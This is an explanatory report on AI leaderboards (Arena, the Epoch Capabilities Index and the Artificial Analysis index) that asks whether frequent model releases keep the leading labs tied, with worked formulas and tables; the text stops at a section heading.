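# Do Regular Model Releases Keep the Leading AI Labs Tied on Benchmarks?

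## What do AI leaderboards measure, and what counts as a tie?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on tests, or by how often people prefer their answers. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks with tools. Researchers and journalists call the companies behind the highest-ranked models frontier labs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, put six companies in the top tier in March 2026: Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), xAI (Grok), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT), and the Chinese companies Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. The top tier changes quickly. The survey described Meta's results as flat since early 2025, but by November 2026 only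 Google ranked above Meta on the leaderboard the survey had used.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer terminal. Automatic tests check each attempt, and the score is the share of attempts that pass.

Labs routinely publish a list of benchmark scores when they launch a model. Outsiders cannot inspect how most leading models work, and trying one for a few days reveals little about how it compares with others, so a score is the quickest public evidence that a new model beats its predecessor and its rivals. For example, Stanford HAI's timeline of notable releases introduces OpenAI's GPT-5.1 partly by its score of about 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 72.8% for GPT-5. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024)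 attributes the dominance of fixed tests with known answers partly to their low cost and the ease of repeating them.

Benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the top models score so high that the test no longer separates them, even if their abilities differ greatly. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both probably ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, while early models of quite unequal ability would all score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The rankings people quote when they call the labs tied therefore either combine many benchmarks into one number (a composite index) or replace the fixed test with human votes.

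### Ratings from votes: the Arena

The best-known ranking by votes opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) attributes it to researchers from five universities, including UC Berkeley and Stanford. The project later became a company, LMArena, which is now called Arena.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either model, a tie, or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. To keep the vote blind, Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name.

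Arena then looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the votes. It uses the rating formula from chess, which gives the probability that model 1 beats model 2 from their ratings R₁ and R₂:

$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}
$$

The 400 is a convention. According to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Arpad Elo, who designed the chess system, wanted a player rated 200 points higher to win about three games in four, and dividing by 400 gives 76%.

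Chess federations update ratings after each game, so recent games weigh more. Arena did the same until December 2023, when it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for win probabilities but fits all the ratings at once to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Arena explained that chess players improve over time but most AI models don't change, so the order of the votes should not matter. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that game-by-game updating never settles on the true values, while fitting all the ratings at once does, provided that true values exist.

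Arena has since added corrections to the fit. One adjusts for the style of an answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more from May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from a new kind of session. Arena found that voters in these sessions favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

The formula converts a rating gap into the leader's expected share of the votes. A lead of 25 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.0625)), or about 54%, and a lead of 97 points gives about 64%. By Stanford HAI's count, the first lab led the fourth by roughly 25 points in March 2026 and roughly 97 a year earlier. Arena's fit counts a tied vote as half a win and half a loss, so the 54% includes half of any ties. If a quarter of the votes were ties, the leader would win 41.5% of the votes and lose 33.5%.

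Only the differences between Arena ratings matter, because adding 1,000 to every model's rating would leave every predicted vote the same. The percentages that sometimes accompany rating gaps are therefore best ignored. Stanford HAI, for example, gives the lead of the top American model over the top Chinese one as "39 points (2.7%)". The 39 points correspond to a 56% win rate, but the 2.7% depends on where the scale's zero is set.

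Each rating also has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the board. In mid-November 2026 the top two models, both from Google, had ratings of 1,526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes. Since November 2025 the board has shown each model's rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that the margins allow. LMArena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

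This rule is generous because it can count two models as tied even when their score intervals don't overlap. On Arena's November board, the leading Google model had a score interval of 1,516 to 1,536 and a rank spread of 1 to 3. Anthropic's best model scored 1,507 ± 6 (1,501 to 1,513) and had a rank spread of 3 to 10. The two count as tied because both could be third.

### A fitted scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

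Votes measure which answer people like better in a chat. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which instead combines results from benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind) set out the method.

The difficulty is that no two models have taken quite the same tests. The data in the paper covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. A plain average would punish a model for having taken the hard tests. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is, using

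$$
\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}
$$

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which governs how fast scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty the predicted score is 50%. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and near 100%, so saturation is part of the formula. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 150 and 155 would score 50% and 73% on it, while models at 170 and 175 would score 98.2% and 99.3%. The models in each pair are equally far apart, but the second pair looks tied.

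The program fits the formula by starting with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusting them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values (regularization). The benchmarks that two models share help put the ones they don't share on the same scale. The fit alone doesn't determine that scale, because shifting all capabilities and difficulties by the same amount, or stretching them and flattening the slopes to match, gives identical predictions. The paper pins the scale to the WinoGrande benchmark. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is 150.

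A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI value. With fewer, one odd result could change the value a lot. Epoch AI refits everything together when new data arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested that model again.

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model. They acknowledge that this is false but keep the assumption for its simplicity. Their predictions fit the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Two labs' models may therefore have quite different strengths even when their ECI is the same.

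### A weighted average: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on each model and averages the results with weights that it chooses itself. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests in four categories, each category counting for a quarter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
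|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces documents for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Runs workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers from long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks in a terminal | 10% |
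| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Completes scientific tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts (10%) without inventing them (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

The index is a weighted sum of test scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. Most of the tests count only a model's first attempt at a task, and when the firm runs a test several times, it averages the runs. AA-Briefcase instead yields a chess-style rating, which the firm converts to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000.

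The meaning of a one-point lead depends on how the index weights its tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for a tenth of the index and has 66 tasks, each run three times, for 198 attempts. A model would have to pass about 20 more of them to gain one index point from that test alone. A 100-point advantage in the AA-Briefcase rating, which would mean winning about 64% of comparisons under the chess formula, adds only three quarters of an index point. A one-point lead on the whole index can therefore come from a clear difference on one test, or from several differences that mostly cancel out.

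Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50 because the tests were harder. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* called scores of 50, 49 and 48 a "three-way tie".

### A model's rank and a lab's rank

All three rankings list models, while the claim that the labs are tied is about companies, and a company can rank much higher among companies than its best model ranks among models. On Arena's board in mid-November 2026, OpenAI's best model was 23rd, but the 22 models above it came from only four companies: nine from Anthropic, seven from Google, five from Meta and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Among companies ranked by their best model, OpenAI was fifth. Its best model was 41 points behind first place, so the formula predicts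 that it would still get about 44% of the votes against the leader.

Some of the crowding comes from listing one model more than once. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and each setting may be listed separately. On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks seventh with the setting on high and 13th without it.

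A lab's best model can also lose rank when a rival releases another model. Meta's best model fell from third in mid-November to fourth on 22 November, after a third Google model arrived just above it. Its rating had barely changed, and Meta was still the second lab. A comparison of labs should therefore use only each lab's best released model on a given day.

### Four meanings of "tied"

Even then, people mean different things by a tie. Most often, they mean that the best models of two labs are only a few points apart on the same day. The Decoder's 50, 49 and 48 are a tie of this kind. Artificial Analysis reported another in September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. How many points count as "a few" depends on the scale and on how fast scores are rising.

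A time gap avoids that problem by measuring how many months earlier the leading model at the time reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 3.5-point deficit equals about three months. Ho and colleagues used the same reasoning. In their data, the ten best models were within 0.2 units of each other on the paper's own scale and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so they concluded that several labs were probably a few months apart.

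Sometimes "tied" means that first place keeps changing hands. This is measured by time in first place, which is how long a model or lab holds the top score before another passes it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI found no later model that had led for much more than three months. A single day's table can't show this kind of tie because it doesn't record how long each leader stayed in first place.

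Finally, a difference may be within measurement error. In June 2026 ProPakistani (2026), a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch AI table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.29 to 161.00. The uncertainty ranges, 158.2 to 169.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, overlap almost entirely, so neither order deserves much weight. Overlap is only a rough guide, because some of the error is common to both models, and a proper test needs the standard error of the difference. A tie of this kind partly reflects the test's limited precision. It means that the evaluators could not tell which model was better, which is a weaker finding than that the models are equal.

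Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, show how far the meanings of "tie" can diverge. In a slow year, Alder reaches 158 points on 1 March and 160 on 1 September, while Birch reaches 158 only on 1 December. The next year, progress is fast and the labs take turns releasing the top-scoring model. Birch releases a model at 166 points on 1 February, Alder one at 174 on 15 March, Birch one at 182 on 1 May, and Alder one at 190 on 15 June. In this example, the difference between any two models' scores is known to within one point.

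| Meaning of "tied" | Slow year, on 1 December | Fast year, on 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Small score gap | Yes: 2 points | No: 8 points |
| Small time gap | No: nine months | Yes: six and a half weeks |
| Frequent changes of first place | No: Alder led all year | Yes: four changes since January |
| Difference within measurement error | No | No |

Someone who looks only at scores will call the labs tied in the slow year, even though Birch needed nine months to match an old result, and will see a clear leader in the fast year, even though each lead lasted only about six weeks. If a second evaluator used fewer tests and knew the differences only to within ten points, both entries in the last row would become "yes", although neither lab had changed.

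### Closeness and release cadence

Release cadence, or how often a lab releases a new or updated model, is high. Arena's changelog records eight new Claude models on the text leaderboard between 6 June and 22 October 2026. Close scores and rapid releases often occur together. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed eight days of launches, after which GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within three.

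Frequent releases can keep published scores close by reducing the part of a gap that comes from finished work waiting to be released, but they don't by themselves reduce the part that comes from one lab's development running behind. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, always have equally good models in-house, and both improve by 14 points a year. If each releases once a year, six months apart, the published gap is always 7 points and the lead changes every six months. If each releases monthly, two weeks apart, the gap is about 0.6 points. But if Birch's development runs a full year behind Alder's, Birch still trails by about 14 points when both release monthly.

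Regular releases and close scores could also occur together for other reasons. Cheaper computing or widely known training methods might let every lab improve quickly, which would produce many releases and similar scores without either causing the other. Close scores might also prompt releases, if a lab hurries out its next model because a rival has drawn level. The eight days in July would look much the same in all these cases. The claim that regular releases keep the labs tied means that their scores would move further apart if they did the same research but released less often, and no leaderboard records what would have happened then.

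## How close have the leading models been since 2023?

In 2023 OpenAI was far ahead of every rival. No lab has held a comparable lead since, but the rankings differ on which labs follow the leader and how closely. In November 2026 Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index, with OpenAI 3 points behind and Google 5. On Arena, Google was first and OpenAI fifth.

### Arena ratings

In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had an Arena rating of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a model with a 205-point lead should win about 76% of head-to-head votes. The lead shrank through 2024 as Google, Anthropic and others released stronger models. By March 2026 Anthropic was first with 1,503, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). With a 22-point lead over OpenAI, Anthropic could expect about 53% of the votes between them.

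Stanford HAI's summary puts four companies within 25 points of each other but lists six, adding Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). The six span 79 points, which would give Anthropic about 61% of the votes against DeepSeek. Stanford HAI also rates two other Chinese companies above Alibaba and DeepSeek, ByteDance with Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464) and Z.ai with GLM-5 (1,454), so DeepSeek was eighth at best.

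Stanford HAI's percentages for rating gaps are not very informative because they depend on the scale's arbitrary zero. They also depend on which rating is used as the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open one as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Percentages also make large gaps sound small. In May 2023, a "15.2%" lead was 174 points, enough to win 73% of the votes.

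The ratings have spread out somewhat since March. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI was 41 points behind first place, up from 22 in March. Some of the change may come from corrections Arena added to its rating calculation in May. The November leaderboard also probably doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released at about that time, because a model needs enough votes before it is listed.

### Time in first place

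The ECI gives a fuller record of which models ranked first and for how long. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. By June 2026, 17 models had taken first place after GPT-4, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

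The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times" and as a sign of much fiercer competition. But the 17 are models, and a lab that replaces its own best model has not lost the lead. Epoch AI's scores and release dates make a count by lab possible. This one starts on 20 June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place:

| Lab in first place | From | Until | Days | Its leading models |
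|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | at least 16 June 2026 | 187 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

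In these two years, first place passed to a new model twelve times but to a different lab only five times. OpenAI led on 597 of the 726 days, or 82%. Each of its three stretches in first place lasted about half a year or more, while no single model stayed there for 100 days. Much of the fall in how long a model stays first, from a year to seven weeks, therefore comes from OpenAI replacing its own models, which shortens each model's stay whether or not a rival is catching up.

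The leads were often narrow. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point (150.5 to 150.0), and GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 1.3 points. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

The margins are so small that refitting the index can change which lab was ahead. The table above uses Epoch AI's scores from mid-2026. In its scores from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro is still ahead of GPT-5.2, by 154.0 to 152.0, so Google would have kept the lead past 11 December. In the May 2026 scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.3 Codex by 0.7 points, which would give Google another two weeks in February and March. Claude Fable 5's one-point lead in June, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first time on top since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disappeared in the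 later scores. If OpenAI lost all these disputed days, it would still have led for about 72% of the period, but the number of times the lead passed between labs is much less certain.

OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed close since then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It scored 166 on the ECI, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

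### What an ECI point is worth in months

At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, the two points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are worth about seven weeks. The pace has varied a lot, though, as a handful of leading models shows:

| From | To | Months | Rise in top ECI score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 15 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 6 | 12.7 | 26 |
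| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 | 7.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 4 | 4.7 | 13 |

The scores come from several fits of the index, so each rate is rough. The average rate from o1 to GPT-6 Astra is just under 14 points a year. The rapid rise in late 2024 came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

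A four-point gap would therefore have taken more than a year to close at the pace of 2023 and early 2024, about two months in late 2024, and three to four months since. GPT-4 stayed first for 352 days partly because the frontier barely moved. During that time, neither OpenAI nor its rivals released a model with a higher ECI.

### Gaps on the Artificial Analysis index

On the Artificial Analysis index, the three best labs started 2026 with scores of 50, 49 and 48. Anthropic and OpenAI were still close in early June. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 7 June, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60.2. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 64.9. That release widened Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 1.2 points to 4.7.

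| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best model | Best model from another lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | 4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 61.4 | GPT-5.5: 60.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 June | 4 | Claude Fable 5: 64.9 | GPT-5.5: 60.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 September | 4 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6: 61 | 5 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | 1 |
| 17 November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 | 3 |

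Scores in different rows of the table are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June but 62 by 1 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the result for Fable 5.1. The firm had almost certainly changed some of the tests in between. The later move to version 5 lowered every leading score.

OpenAI narrowed the gap twice between these dates. GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable 5 in July. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1 on 9 September, though on a revised set of tests. Anthropic then moved ahead again. No other lab was ahead of Anthropic on any of these dates, so the labs were close but did not take turns in first place. Instead, Anthropic repeatedly pulled ahead by about five points, and OpenAI then caught up or nearly did.

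Fable 5's 4.7-point lead was real, but it equaled only about seven weeks of progress at the pace of early that year. On version 4 of the index, the top score rose from 50 in January to 64.9 in June, or about three points a month. One-point gaps mean much less, because the same model's score can change by that much. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October and 59 in November on the same major version of the index.

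Google has moved in and out of the leading group. It was third in January and 4.2 points behind Anthropic on 7 June. By early September its best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth, as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted. Google had planned to release a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but still had not done so. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google came next with 50 points, eight behind first. Three weeks later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, five points behind.

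xAI's position changed even more. Its Grok 4.3 was 8 points behind the leader on 7 June, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best on 1 September, and on version 5 in late October no xAI model scored above 50. New releases explain part of this, and the change of tests may explain some of the rest. The three-way tie of January had become a two-lab contest by October.

### Standings in November 2026

| Ranking | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
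|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 |
| ECI, November | Claude Fable 5.2: top two | GPT-6.2 Astra: top two | Below the top two |
| Arena, mid-November (best model) | 1,507 | 1,485 | 1,526 |
| GDPx, 26 November | Below first | GPT-6.2 Astra: first | Below first |

The score of 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 62, up from 57 for GPT-6 Astra. On 18 November, a day after that article, Google's Gemini 4 Neon improved slightly on Gemini 4 Carbon.

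*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) refers to the two models as the top models on the ECI. Hong tried them and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The index compares models with each other, so a top score does not show that a model works as well as a person.

GDPx, a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields where its makers expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

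In the same month, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index, Google led Arena and OpenAI led GDPx, so which lab is ahead depends on the ranking, at least among these three. The size of the lead is also hard to state in general, because Anthropic's 3-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index and Google's 41-point lead on Arena are on unrelated scales.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models. These open-weight models have stayed behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months and 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11) from January to May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

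The figures of four months and 8 points seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Gaining 8 points in four months would require a pace of 24 points a year, and the ECI has risen that fast only briefly, in late 2024.

The explanation lies mostly in how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score and finds the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. To test this, it draws many random samples, with repeats, from all its benchmark scores and refits the index to each sample. The open-weight model counts as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these refits. A model can therefore count as caught up with a leader whose score is several points higher. The 8-point figure is the average difference between the two best scores, without this allowance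 for uncertainty.

Epoch AI also tried a stricter rule, under which the open-weight model must have the higher score. This increases the lag from four months to six and reduces the implied pace from 24 points a year to 16. For example, on 28 May 2026, the last day of the study, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6, and the best model overall was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass 151.6, on 18 November 2025, just over six months earlier.

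Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so that comparison also fits a normal pace of progress. In the same set of scores, the top ECI score rose at a rate of about 13 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026. The four-month figure is therefore not evidence that progress at the frontier had sped up, and six months is the better figure to use with the 8-point gap.

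Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because open-weight developers tune their models harder for public benchmarks. The leading closed labs also don't always release their most capable models, so the comparison leaves those out.

Artificial Analysis reports that the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 when version 5 of its index replaced version 4. Version 5 was the first to give most of its weight, 60%, to tests with private questions or answers. The wider gap fits Epoch AI's first reason, but Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded several tests at once, so the privacy of the tests may not be the cause. The 12-point figure may also understate the lead, because the open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download.

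On Arena, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model has widened and narrowed more than once. The closed model led by 174 points in May 2023 but by only 7 in August 2024, after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. New closed models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then widened the gap, which was 49 points by March 2026.

Chinese labs make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag of Chinese models is a related measure. According to Epoch AI, every model that led the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Later scores fit that average. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model from May 2026, had an ECI of 153.2. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that score, seven months before mid-June 2026.

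Another reason to prefer the stricter six-month estimate of the open-weight lag is that it is close to the seven-month estimate for Chinese models as a whole. Most open-weight models are Chinese, so it would be odd if they were much closer to the frontier than Chinese models overall, as the four-month estimate suggests.

Stanford HAI used Arena's ratings to reach a very different conclusion, that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was rated 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 was rated 1,405. A model with a 5-point lead would be expected to win less than 51% of votes against the other. Stanford HAI also writes that DeepSeek briefly surpassed the American models, but these two ratings put it slightly behind. By March 2026 the American lead was 39 points.

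### Why the rankings give different answers

The contrast between "seven months" and "5 points" arises partly because the figures cover different periods. Seven months is the average lag over about three years, including a lag of 14 months, while 5 points was the gap in the single month when it was smallest. Even in that month, the ECI gap was wider than the Arena gap. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-R1 at about 139 and o1 at about 143, and it found that Chinese models have lagged by at least four months at all times since 2023.

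The rest of the contrast probably comes from what people ask on Arena. Visitors choose their own prompts, and if both models can answer most of them well, a big difference in ability on hard tasks hardly affects their overall ratings. Suppose two models are equally good on 80% of prompts, and one wins 75% of the votes on the rest. It would win 55% of all votes, a lead of about 35 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be 191 points. A benchmark made up entirely of hard tasks would show this larger difference.

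xAI's results show how far apart the rankings can be for one lab. In March 2026 it was second on Arena, 8 points behind Anthropic. The following month it released Grok 4.3 Beta, which had an ECI of 148.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out six days later with 161.3, more than 12 points higher, and GPT-5 had already reached 150 in August 2025. People liked xAI's answers almost as much as anyone's, while its models did much worse on Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks.

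The choice of benchmarks can also change which model leads. When GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the full ECI, Lee found that it trailed by three points, 164 to 167, on the software engineering tests alone.

Finally, the rankings don't always compare the same models. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more computation on each answer, and Epoch AI includes them. In Epoch's mid-2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but the ordinary GPT-5.5 was 2.4 points behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5 with the ordinary GPT-5.5 and found Fable 5 ahead by nearly five points. Much of the apparent disagreement about who was ahead in June 2026 is therefore due to the evaluators using different OpenAI models.

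## Do labs that release more often stay nearer the top?

Labs that release more often do broadly stay nearer the top, but probably not because of the releases themselves. A lab whose research is going well has more to release. In 2025 OpenAI launched models on ten days and Google on eleven, and both stayed fairly close to the top of the ECI, while Meta launched on one day and fell far behind. A lab that already releases every month or two would gain about one ECI point or less by launching even more often.

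### What frequent releases can do by themselves

This example again uses the invented labs Alder and Birch. Both improve by g points a month, and Birch's development runs L months behind Alder's. Each lab releases its best model every T months, and their releases are T/2 months apart.

On the day Alder releases, Birch's newest model is T/2 months old, and it was already L months behind Alder's research when it came out. On the day Birch releases, its research is still L months behind, but now Alder's newest model is T/2 months old. So

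$$
\text{Alder's lead} =
\begin{cases}
g\,(L + T/2) & \text{after Alder releases}\\
g\,(L - T/2) & \text{after Birch releases}
\end{cases}
$$

If L is less than T/2, Alder's lead after Birch's release is negative, which means that Birch takes first place. If L is more than T/2, Birch never leads. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI found, so g is about 1.17. With a lag of two months, the formula gives:

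| Each lab releases every | After Alder's release | After Birch's release | Average size of the gap | Changes of first place a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Alder leads by 9.3 | Birch leads by 4.7 | 7.0 | 2 |
| 6 months | Alder leads by 5.8 | Birch leads by 1.2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 months | Alder leads by 4.7 | Level | 2.3 | 0 |
| 2 months | Alder leads by 3.5 | Alder leads by 1.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
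| 1 month | Alder leads by 2.9 | Alder leads by 1.8 | 2.3 | 0 |

Moving from yearly to four-monthly releases cuts the average gap by two thirds. Releasing more often than that does not reduce it further, because the remaining gap is due entirely to the two-month lag. Faster releases also stop the lead from changing hands, so the race would look less close if judged by lead changes, even though the average gap had shrunk.

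A lab can also release more often than its rival. Its newest model is then T/2 months old on average, with its own value of T, so Alder's average lead becomes

$$
g\left(L + \frac{T_{\text{Birch}} - T_{\text{Alder}}}{2}\right)
$$

Releasing more often helps a lab much more if its releases are currently far apart. If Birch switches from a release every six months to one every month, it gains two and a half months, or 2.9 points. If it switches from every two months to every month, it gains half a month, or 0.6 points, which is less than the measurement error on most ECI scores.

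The calculation assumes that both labs progress at the same steady rate, that each release is the best model the lab has, that launches come at regular intervals, and that launching takes nothing away from research. Real labs don't meet any of these assumptions. For example, they sometimes hold models back for safety reasons, and their progress is uneven. In Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Anthropic's previous best by 7.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 beat its predecessor by only 0.8. A big enough jump can put a trailing lab in first place even when it would never lead under the formula.

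### Why fast research produces frequent releases

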